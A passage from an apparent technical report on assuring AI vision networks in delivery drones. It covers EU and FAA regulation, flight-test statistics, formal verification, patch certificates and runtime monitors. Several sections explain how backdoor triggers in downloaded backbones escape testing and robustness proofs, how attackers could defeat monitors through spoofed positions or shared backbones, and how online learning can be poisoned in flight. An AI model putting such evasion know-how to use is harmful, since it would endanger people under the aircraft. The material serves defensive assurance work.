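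Article 25 addresses the missing documentation by requiring a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. With such an agreement, the drone maker could demand training records. But the article exempts suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's guidelines associate that term with models that generate language, images or video, so the exemption almost certainly covers an open-source backbone that only labels pixels, and its publisher wouldn't have to provide those records.

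The exemption is reasonable because a student who shares a network for free can't be expected to answer questions from every company that downloads it, and many would stop sharing if they had to. But the drone maker still has to meet its own obligations with whatever documentation the student provided.

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products under EU aviation law, including drones. Instead, Article 108 changes the aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108* reproduces the wording, which refers to Chapter III, Section 2. That section includes Article 15, so EASA has to consider poisoned components when it drafts its rules. Even a commercial supplier's duty to cooperate under Article 25 doesn't automatically carry over to aviation, because that article is in Section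 3. A drone maker would therefore have to secure the records by contract.

"Taken into account" is also weaker than "applied", so EASA could turn Article 15 into either a detailed test for tampered backbones or a general instruction to consider poisoning. IS-01 already contains something like the general instruction.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that these two articles extend the duty to seven more articles of the aviation law and leave aviation's own approval system in place. This changes little for drones, because the articles on uncrewed aircraft were already covered in 2024.

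A new definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) could matter more. Under it, an AI system is a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for automation, convenience or better performance do not count. A network that finds ground free of people seems to have a safety purpose, but its maker could describe it as a way to automate deliveries and a separate obstacle sensor as the safety system. The network's classification may then depend on whether the authorities accept that description.

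The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). That date is only a rough guide for drones, because the requirements will apply through aviation rules that EASA has not finished. The Act does not cover drones used exclusively for military purposes.

### The American approach

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, has so far set out principles more than detailed objectives. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* has no list comparable to RU-01, RU-02 and RU-03. The roadmap separates systems that stop learning before they fly from those that continue to learn in service, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with less critical uses. It also relies on industry standards, so the delay to ARP6983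 is a problem in both the United States and Europe.

For small drones, the FAA has often judged the whole aircraft by how it flies. It certified the Matternet M2 in 2022 based largely on durability and reliability tests, in which the maker must fly the drone for many hours under realistic conditions without certain failures. In August 2025 it proposed going further for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight, by letting makers declare that their drones meet accepted standards instead of getting each design certified.

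Flight testing doesn't require records from whoever trained the backbone, so a manufacturer using a downloaded network can complete it. It is also good at finding problems that a paperwork review would miss, such as a camera that shakes or a network that slows down in the heat. But it would reveal a backdoor only if the trigger happened to be in view during a test flight.

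## Testing and proving the behaviour of a runway object classifier

The evidence from flight tests like those the FAA accepts is a simple count of flights and failures. If the delivery drone lands many times without a failure, its maker can calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

### What a run of clean landings shows

Suppose each landing fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n landings without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the maker sets this chance to 5%:

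(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier completes n landings without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a higher rate would produce a clean run that long less than 5% of the time. To show that at most one landing in 100,000 goes wrong, the maker needs about 300,000 clean landings. That would take about 50 days at Amazon's rate of nearly 6,000 flights a day, but more than 16 years for a company making 50 landings a day. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the maker would need about 474,000 landings. If the maker retrains the network, the count starts again, because the earlier landings tested a different network.

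The landings also have to be independent and typical of later use, so ten landings on the same lawn on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one.

The number of trials needed depends on what else protects the aircraft. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give illustrative figures for an aircraft that finds the runway with a camera. If other systems check the network's output, failing to find the runway once in 10,000 approaches might be acceptable, and 30,000 approaches without a failure could show that the network meets that target. For large passenger and cargo aircraft, the target for catastrophic failures is no more than one in a billion flight hours, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). Showing that by testing alone would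 take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Simulation can reduce the number of trials. Durand and colleagues favour a method that concentrates simulated landings on the conditions most likely to cause failures, then corrects for how rare those conditions are. For example, if low sun occurs in 1% of real landings but 50% of simulated ones, each failure in low sun counts as one fiftieth of a failure. This works only if the simulator's images are realistic and the engineers have thought of the right conditions.

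### Why random tests miss a trigger

Suppose a backdoor's trigger has a chance of 1 in 10 million of appearing in any one test image. The chance that 100,000 test images all lack it is

(1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The test therefore misses the trigger about 99% of the time. The maker would need around 30 million images for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. A specific pattern may be rarer still. If each of 25 squares were randomly black or white, they would form one particular chessboard, like the trigger in the landing-pad experiment, about once in 34 million tries.

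After testing the network on 100,000 clean images, the maker can correctly say that it fails on fewer than 3 in 100,000 ordinary images. But an attacker who paints the trigger beside a landing site raises the trigger's chance of appearing there from 1 in 10 million to nearly 1.

Durand and colleagues argue that the finished model and a carefully guarded test set are enough to check that a network performs well across its operational design domain. If they are right, the missing training records of a downloaded backbone would matter much less. Their argument is reasonable for accidental failures, but not for hidden triggers.

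### How a verifier reaches a proof

Formal verification checks a whole set of inputs at once, including images that nobody has taken. An engineer states a property, which consists of a set of inputs and the outputs that must not occur for any of them. The verifier then searches the set for an input that produces a forbidden output. It finds one, called a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

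The search is possible because many networks consist of linear pieces. Their neurons use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once the verifier has determined which neurons have positive inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose lowest value is easy to find.

Take a network with two neurons, a and b, that answers "vehicle" when its score is above zero. Its input x is the change in brightness of one part of the image, anywhere from −1 to 1:

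a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), score = 1.5 − a − b

The verifier starts with rough bounds. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This settles nothing, because a and b can never both be 1. The verifier therefore splits the problem in two:

- if x is zero or more, b is 0 and the score is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5;
- if x is below zero, a is 0 and the score is 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5.

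The score stays above zero in both cases, so the verifier has proved that no permitted change in brightness makes the network miss the vehicle. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, x = 1 would be a counterexample, because its score would be −0.2.

Every neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, the rough bounds show that most neurons stay on one side of zero throughout a small set of inputs, so the verifier only has to split the rest. The number of cases can still grow very quickly with larger networks or larger sets of inputs.

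The method's best-known early success was on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. One version uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to advise which way to turn. In 2017 a team led by Guy Katz checked ten properties of these networks with the verifier Reluplex. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex as the first solver of its kind built for deep networks.

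The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. An engineer can therefore define a dangerous situation, such as another aircraft close ahead and approaching, as a range for each input. Nobody can write down the set of all pixel values that show a person, so researchers testing vision networks usually start from a photograph with a known label and ask whether the network's answer stays the same under every small change to it. They call this property local robustness.

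### The Airbus classifier

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) studied a prototype image classifier from Airbus in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. Airbus had recorded video on 400 flights, and the team cut out objects seen during taxiing. The network labels each cut-out as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, shrunk from 224 by 224. It correctly labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%). Airbus does not plan to use this network in its products.

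The team tested three kinds of change, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1:

- noise changes each pixel independently, by no more than a set limit;
- brightness adds the same amount to every pixel;
- contrast stretches or shrinks each pixel's distance from an average grey.

To handle brightness, they added a layer with one extra input in front of the network. That input feeds into every pixel, so the Marabou verifier could treat the brightness shift as a single unknown number. Contrast works similarly, but because it multiplies the pixel values, they had to build a separate network for every image.

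The table shows the results for images that the network labelled correctly. The contrast rows cover all 1,145 of these images. The other rows cover 1,097, because the analysis timed out on the remaining 48.

| Largest change allowed | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
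| Contrast 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast 90% | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise 0.05 and brightness 0.1 | 194 | 371 | 532 |
| Noise 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because outdoor light is hard to predict but engineers can partly control camera noise. However, the comparison is not quite even, because the verifier can vary 1,024 numbers separately when testing noise but only one when testing brightness. Any brightness shift of 0.05 is also a permitted pattern of noise, so noise of a given size can never be less harmful than a brightness shift of the same size.

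A counterexample also shows the worst case, a noise pattern that fools the network but that a camera sensor might almost never produce at random. The 325 counterexamples at noise 0.05 are therefore better evidence of what an attacker with access to the digital image could do than of how the network would behave with a poor camera.

The proofs took a lot of computing for such a small network. A brightness query took about a minute on average. Proving an image stable took about 5 minutes at noise 0.05 and 31 minutes at noise 0.1, counting only the queries that finished. The team allowed up to 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per image. Because a counterexample for a small change is also one for any larger change, and a proof for a large change covers all smaller ones, the team could settle 59% of the noise and brightness queries without running the verifier, which still ran 13,231 times.

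Each proof covers one photograph and the images very close to it. At noise 0.05, the network was both correct and provably stable on 235 of the 1,342 test images, a certified accuracy of 17.5%. This is a minimum, since many of the undecided images may also be stable. A new photograph, taken at another airport for example, would have no proof. To estimate how often the network would be stable on new photographs, Airbus would have to assume that the test images are typical, as it would in ordinary testing.

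### How far verifiers have come since

Verifiers have improved quickly. In 2023 Durand and colleagues considered them too slow and too limited for real aviation networks, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) still puts the limit at a few thousand neurons. The latest results of VNN-COMP, an annual verifier competition, go well beyond that limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verifiers, up from seven ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

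α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines rough bounds with splitting, as in the example above, and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Anthropic's AI coding tool, Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems originally took days to solve, and the original runs on others did not finish.

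The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the vision problems.

| Network | What may change | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 138 million weights | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, 3.6 million weights | All pixels, slightly | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone | All pixels, slightly | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two vision transformers, under 80,000 weights each | All pixels, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
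| Three traffic-sign networks, up to 1.8 million weights | All pixels, by varying amounts | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers, up to 7.4 million weights | Camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |

Verifiers can now prove some properties of VGG16, a backbone that people download and the type of network that Ahmari and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise landing pads. But the number of weights doesn't reliably show how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's neurons fixed. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth of the size of VGG16.

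The landing drone's Swin-L backbone is a transformer, which makes it harder to verify. It has over 2,500 times as many weights as the transformers in the competition, and those labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result calls for caution because the problem set excluded most images with known counterexamples, so a verifier that wrongly declared everything safe would have been hard to catch. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

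The YOLO result is closer to what a drone needs, but the property is weak because it holds if at least one box still identifies the right object, whatever else the detector outputs. The camera problems are also of limited use because they permit only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree, and a hovering drone moves further than that between two frames.

Another set of problems in the competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers put a second network in front of it, which draws the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent other variations in the scene. An engineer can then state a property in terms of position and heading, as with ACAS Xu, instead of starting from individual photographs. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.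 The proofs hold for every view the second network can draw, but those views might not include a wet taxiway or a painted symbol.

Developers can also train a network so that proofs are easier to find, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way to sort everyday photographs into ten classes, a task on which ordinary networks exceed 90% accuracy. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, one such network labelled 83.5% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. With changes of up to 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.5% and accuracy on clean images was 57.2%, which would be too low for a delivery drone.

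Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would catch many such errors, but not those caused by the difference between exact arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic of the drone's computer.

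### A patch that the proof does not cover

Most of these vision proofs cover images in which every pixel changes slightly, but not images in which a few pixels change completely, as when an attacker puts a sticker on the ground. For example, a proof for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel does not cover a 224 by 224 image in which a 5 by 5 patch has turned from black to white. The patch is only 25 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.05%, but each of them has changed by 255/255.

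A network can therefore have a backdoor and a valid proof of robustness. Suppose c measures how strongly a chessboard stands out in the image, from 0 for a plain landing pad to 1 for a black-and-white pattern, and the network computes

score = 4 − 18 × max(0, c − 0.5)

A plain pad scores 4, which means "safe pad". Brightening half the squares by 2/255 and darkening the rest by the same amount raises c to only about 0.016. This is far below 0.5, so the score stays at exactly 4, and a verifier will correctly prove that no such change matters. A full chessboard raises c to 1 and lowers the score to −5.

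A verifier could check 5-by-5 patches directly by letting the 25 pixels in the patch take any value while the rest of the image stays fixed. But the patch fits into the image in 220 × 220 = 48,400 positions, and each position needs a separate query. At one minute per query, checking a single photograph would take more than a month.

### Certificates against patches

Some defences make the proof easier by changing how the software uses the network. PatchCleanser, a widely used example, runs the network repeatedly on the same image, each time with a mask covering a different part. The mask positions are chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the network gives the same label every time, the software accepts it. If one mask leads to a different label from the majority, the software keeps that mask in place and adds a second mask in each position in turn. It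 accepts the minority label only if the network gives that label every time, and otherwise uses the majority label.

Suppose the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. An attacker who then adds a patch cannot change the final answer, whatever the patch looks like. The first mask that hides the patch produces the same picture as it would on the clean image, so the network labels it correctly under any second mask. If a different first mask leads to a wrong label, that label is rejected in the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the network then gives the correct label.

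This guarantee also holds against attacks not yet invented, as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) notes of such defences. PercepGuard, the check that Xie and colleagues evaded with redesigned umbrellas, had no such guarantee. But a certificate applies only to patches up to a stated size, though researchers usually allow for much more than 25 pixels. *CertMask* (2025), for example, tests squares covering 1% to 3% of the image, roughly 500 to 1,500 pixels at this resolution.

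PatchCleanser cannot certify many of the images it labels correctly. On ImageNet, it labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, but its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). For the other correctly labelled images, a patch that changes the label may or may not exist.

The same defence almost failed on German traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 1.7% and 4.8% for two networks, against patches covering 2.4% of the image. The networks had not been trained on masked signs and often misclassified them. Training designed for masked images raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Against actual patches, the original defence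 was slightly worse than no defence, with accuracies of 72.8% and 74.6% compared with 76.1% and 76.6% for the undefended networks. The new training raised the defended accuracies to 80.9% and 85.7%. The patches were digital, and each network was trained only once, so the exact figures could change.

The amount of computation may be a bigger obstacle for a drone than the loss of accuracy. Certifying one sign took 666 runs of the network, which matches 36 single masks plus their 630 pairs. In flight, the software can stop after the single masks if they all agree, but even 36 runs per camera frame is a lot for a small onboard computer.

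These certificates also start from a clean image with a known label, and a drone in flight has neither. *MRCert* (2026) therefore tries to certify images that may already contain a patch. Other defences only have to raise an alarm when a patch might have changed the answer, without recovering the correct label. This is easier, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes one such defence that can certify almost every image it labels correctly. An alarm may be enough for a landing drone, since the drone can look for another spot.

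PatchCleanser's proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so it should also hold for a backdoored backbone, as long as the whole trigger fits under a mask and the clean image passes the check. It is therefore one of the few defences that would work against both a printed patch and a hidden trigger without the defender knowing what either looks like.

PatchCleanser would be difficult to use on the landing network. It protects a single label for the whole image, whereas the landing network labels every pixel, and a mask could hide a person the drone has to avoid. The limit on patch size is another problem. If the camera sees a square of ground as wide as the drone's altitude, a symbol one metre across fills about 0.1% of the image from 30 metres up. Below about 7 metres it fills more than 2%, and a certificate for 2% patches no longer applies.

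## A landing system that checks its own vision in flight

No test or proof before flight can cover every scene the delivery drone will meet, so its maker may want a further check during the landing. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The usual arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, has three parts. A capable but unproven component, here the vision network, proposes an action. A separate, simpler runtime monitor accepts or rejects it. If the monitor rejects it, a verified controller takes over and carries out a fallback manoeuvre.

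According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally designed Simplex to safely try out new controllers and update control software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the fallback need not do the same job as the component it replaces. For example, a drone that can't find a landing spot can still hover.

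Adding a monitor and a fallback to the network is attractive to a maker using a downloaded backbone, because the safety argument depends mainly on parts the maker built and can test. But the monitor must detect danger in time and must not fail in the same situations as the network, and the fallback must be safe from wherever the drone is when it takes over.

Even a correct alarm can come too late for the drone to stop. Suppose the drone descends at 2 metres per second, the monitor takes half a second to react, and the drone brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It drops 1 metre before it starts to brake and another metre while braking, so it cannot stop in time if a child runs underneath when it is 1.5 metres above the child's head.

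Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, that a monitor and a fallback cannot generally replace assurance of the network itself. A taxiing aircraft can brake as a fallback, but standing still on a runway may be dangerous. Recognising danger can also require a monitor as complex as the network it checks, and switching between controllers can cause new accidents. Their objection is strongest for tasks such as spotting other aircraft. A landing drone is an easier case because it can usually climb away, and measuring whether the ground is flat is simpler than recognising everything on it.

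### A network that reports its uncertainty

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a vision system that checks itself as an aircraft approaches a runway. Their network, which uses a pretrained backbone, finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image. Ordinary software then calculates the camera's position and orientation from where the corners appear.

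For each coordinate of each corner, the network also outputs a standard deviation, σ. A coordinate of 112 pixels with a σ of 1 means that the true value should lie between 110 and 114 about 95% of the time. Nobody can label a training image with the correct σ, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. The standard loss for one coordinate is

loss = ½ (error / σ)² + ln σ

If the error is 2 pixels, a σ of 0.5 gives a loss of 7.3, a σ of 2 gives 1.2 and a σ of 8 gives 2.1. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical error size for similar images.

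The team trained the models on 10,093 images from LARD, a public collection of runway images, and used another 1,261 for validation. They cropped each image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. The average error was 0.80 pixels with the ResNet18 backbone, 0.65 with ResNet50 and 0.50 with EfficientNet B5. With a conventional output layer on the same backbones, the errors were 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels. All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop.

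Uncertainties are calibrated if they match the actual errors, so that 95% ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. Valentin and colleagues also checked that σ was usually small, because a network could output the same large σ for every image and still be calibrated. They found a typical value of about 1 pixel. The ResNet18 version was slightly overconfident, and increasing every σ by about 20% would have calibrated it fully on the validation images.

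The system may do worse on an unfamiliar runway. Valentin and colleagues split the images into training and validation sets at random, so images of the same runway could appear in both. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used the same collection but kept all images of a runway in the same set, because they are so alike that a random split leaks information. The images were also cropped on the assumption that something had already found the runway.

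### Rejecting corners that don't fit together

A network can output a small σ and still be badly wrong, especially on unfamiliar images. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a check adapted from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver often picks up signals from more satellites than it needs, so one faulty signal will be inconsistent with the rest.

Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation take only six numbers. That leaves two numbers' worth of spare information. The software finds the position that fits the corners best, works out where the corners should appear from there, and measures the eight mismatches m:

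S = (m₁/σ₁)² + (m₂/σ₂)² + … + (m₈/σ₈)²

If the reported uncertainties are right, S exceeds a limit t with probability e^(−t/2), so a limit of about 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. Mismatches of 2 pixels in every coordinate, each with a σ of 1, give an S of 32, and the software rejects the image. If each σ were 3, S would be 3.6 and the software would accept the image.

The false alarm rate depends on calibration. If every σ needs the 20% correction but doesn't get it, S is 1.44 times too large, and the false alarm rate rises from 1 to about 8 in 1,000. At 30 images a second, that would be a false alarm roughly every 4 seconds instead of every 33.

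In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When Valentin and colleagues introduced an error of this size into all the validation images, the values of S were clearly separate from the normal ones. However, 184 metres is a large error, and they report no detection rate for smaller ones.

The check also cannot detect perfectly correlated errors, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. If all four corners shift just as they would if the aircraft were 20 metres further left, they still fit a possible position, and S stays near zero. Accidental errors will rarely match a possible position this closely, but an attacker could train a backdoor to produce exactly this shift.

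The delivery drone could use the method on a marked landing pad of known size, but not on a lawn, which has no corners at known positions to compare against.

### Detecting images unlike the training data

Another kind of monitor checks for images that differ from the training data, a method called out-of-distribution detection. Dario and colleagues tested it on a small pretrained YOLOv5 model fine-tuned to find runways. By their strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated test images.

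The researchers compared three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft was within the agreed approach path, using position data that a real aircraft would get from its other sensors. The second measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected images with values that were extreme compared with those of the training images. The third compared the detector's internal values with those it had produced when it was correct. The table gives percentages of all test images.

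| Monitor | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Aircraft position | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Detector's internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct results. Dario and colleagues consider that rejection rate too high for a safety-critical system.

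The monitor based on the detector's internal values has the best results in the table but did badly when the team degraded the images. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this monitor accepted nearly all of those errors (76.9% of all images). The monitor based on image statistics accepted none, but only because it rejected every image. In medium fog, the image-statistics monitor cut accepted errors from 26.1% to 6.2% of all images, but it also rejected about 79% of the images on which the detector was right. Neither monitor helped much with medium frosted-glass blur.

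Some failures come from the detection methods themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors test whether a network's features or confidence look unusual, not whether the image is unfamiliar. A green tarpaulin over a swimming pool, for example, might produce features typical of a lawn. According to *CORE* (2026), detectors that use only the output scores cannot identify an unfamiliar image when the network gives a confident answer. In its tests, feature-based detectors varied most between convolutional networks and transformers, so results from a YOLO model may not carry over to the landing drone's Swin backbone.

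These monitors may not flag an attacker's symbol either, because a small painted pattern hardly changes the brightness or the number of edges in a photograph of a whole street.

### A monitor for the delivery drone

A better monitor for the delivery drone would work independently of the camera. Suppose the maker adds a lidar, which measures the height of the ground, and a geofence, which is a stored map of roads, buildings and water where the drone must not land. The monitor rejects a spot if anything there stands more than 20 centimetres above the surrounding ground or if the spot is in a forbidden area.

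| Hazard that the network labels as safe | Height check | Geofence |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car | Rejects | Rejects only in a mapped area |
| Standing person | Rejects | Rejects only in a mapped area |
| Empty road | Accepts | Rejects if the map is current |
| Covered swimming pool | Accepts | Accepts unless the pool is on the map |

When the monitor rejects a spot, the drone climbs to a set height, hovers and signals the remote pilot for help. This is safe only if the air above is clear. One Amazon drone hit a cable while climbing away from a delivery. The battery must also have enough charge, so the maker has to reserve energy for the climb and choose a second fallback, such as a known emergency site, for when that reserve runs low.

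Rejecting too many landing spots can also be dangerous. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) found that a monitor for emergency landings sometimes made the outcome worse by rejecting good spots, since the drone may then have to land in a less safe one.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose there is a hazard at the proposed spot. The network misses one such hazard in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100. The chance that both miss it is

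P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the network has missed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is 1 in 100 and the result is 1 in 100,000. But rain can blur a camera image and also disrupt lidar, as it did in Amazon's 2024 crashes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose it rains on 1% of these landings, and in rain the network misses 9% of hazards and the monitor misses 50%. In dry weather they miss 0.01% and 0.5%. Their overall miss rates are still about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but they both miss the same hazard about 45 times in 100,000, which is 45 times as often as if their failures were independent.

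A monitor built on the same backbone as the network it checks makes the problem much worse. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) tested a similar design. The network labelled a reduced-resolution camera image to find landing spots, and the monitor then ran the same network on a full-resolution patch around each spot. If the monitor rejected every spot, the drone would stop its motors and open a parachute.

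On 70 clear images, the monitor rejected 82% of the unsafe spots and 10.5% of the safe ones. In simulated fog, it rejected only 66% of the unsafe spots but 20% of the safe ones. The sharper image clearly helped, and on average the complete system chose safer places than a drone that opened its parachute immediately. But fog degrades both runs of the network, and so would a hidden trigger, which might even be more visible in the sharper patch.

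If the backbone turns an image of a road containing the trigger into the features of a walkway, every output that relies on those features is based on the same error. When the network misses the road, the monitor's chance of missing it too could then be close to 100%. The same could happen if the maker bought the monitor from another company that had used the same public backbone. An AI bill of materials for each product would help reveal the shared backbone.

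Running two copies of the same software therefore gives little protection against a flaw in its design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to reduce the number of shared weaknesses.

An attacker changes the calculation even when the monitor is independent. Someone who paints a working trigger raises the network's chance of missing the hazard from 0.1% to almost 100%, so safety depends on the monitor alone. The attacker can also choose the hazard that the monitor handles worst, such as an empty road, where the height check doesn't help and safety depends entirely on the geofence.

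The attacker might also interfere with the geofence, for instance by sending false satellite signals that make the drone appear to be one street away from its true location. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor treats its missed alarms, false alarms and delays as random. An attacker who corrupts the monitor's measurements breaks that assumption.

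### Whether a backdoored network can be confidently wrong

A network is unlikely to have low confidence when a trigger misleads it, as the toy landing-pad network shows. It gave a clean pad a score of 4 and a pad with the chessboard a score of −5. The usual formula for turning a score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), gives 98.2% confidence that the clean pad is safe and 99.3% confidence that the pad with the chessboard is unsafe. The network is more confident when it is wrong because it learned in training that the chessboard is an extremely reliable sign of an unsafe pad.

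Real networks can behave this way too. One way to estimate uncertainty is to run the network several times with dropout, which switches off random neurons, and measure how much the outputs vary. *PSBD* (2024) reports lower uncertainty for triggered images than for clean ones, because the trigger is easier to learn than the contents of the picture.

A model's unusual certainty about an image could be a sign that the image contains a backdoor trigger. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) found that dropout helped identify triggered images in a complex face-recognition network, though not in a very simple one. But according to *PSBD*, this kind of measurement may not work across different attacks. The measurement is also slow. When Guerin and colleagues added dropout to their monitor, the time per clear image rose from about 2 seconds to 35, with almost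 no improvement.

An attacker can also target the reported confidence directly, as *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) showed with language models. No one seems to have published a similar attack on a landing network. Still, the maker should treat high confidence as evidence only when the images are ordinary and the network has not been tampered with.

### Networks that keep learning in flight

The drone described so far keeps its weights fixed after take-off. Some experimental drones use online learning, meaning they keep training during flight to adapt to new surroundings. This lets an attacker poison a model that was clean at take-off, without touching any file.

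In their 2026 USENIX Security paper on the *FIRA* system, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues studied how to investigate crashes caused in this way. In their landing scenario, the network finds the landing pad and then labels new camera images itself. The drone updates the network's weights after every 32 images. An attacker puts a pattern near the real pad, and the network gradually learns to recognize the pattern as a landing pad. Later, it sends the drone to the pattern even when no pad is there.

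If the drone is lost, investigators have only the old, clean model on the ground. Sending back every new set of weights would take too long. The weights in just one layer of the team's small network occupy about 5.5 megabytes, which would take 9 seconds to send at 5 megabits per second and 3 minutes at 0.25 megabits per second.

FIRA therefore sends only part of the model. Before the flight, it analyses the drone's software to map how data can pass from the camera through the network to the motors. It also ranks groups of neurons by how much they contribute to each output. During the flight, the drone sends selected sensor and control messages along with the weights of the highest-ranked groups. After a crash, FIRA starts from the moment the motors behaved abnormally and traces the messages backwards. If this leads back to the network, FIRA inserts the received weights into the copy of the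 model on the ground and scans that copy for a backdoor.

The team simulated 48 crashes, one for each combination of four missions, four versions of the flight software and three data rates. FIRA correctly attributed 46 of them, or 95.8%. Huang and colleagues say sending about 5% of the neuron groups was enough, although the smallest selection in their detailed results is 70 of 960, or 7%.

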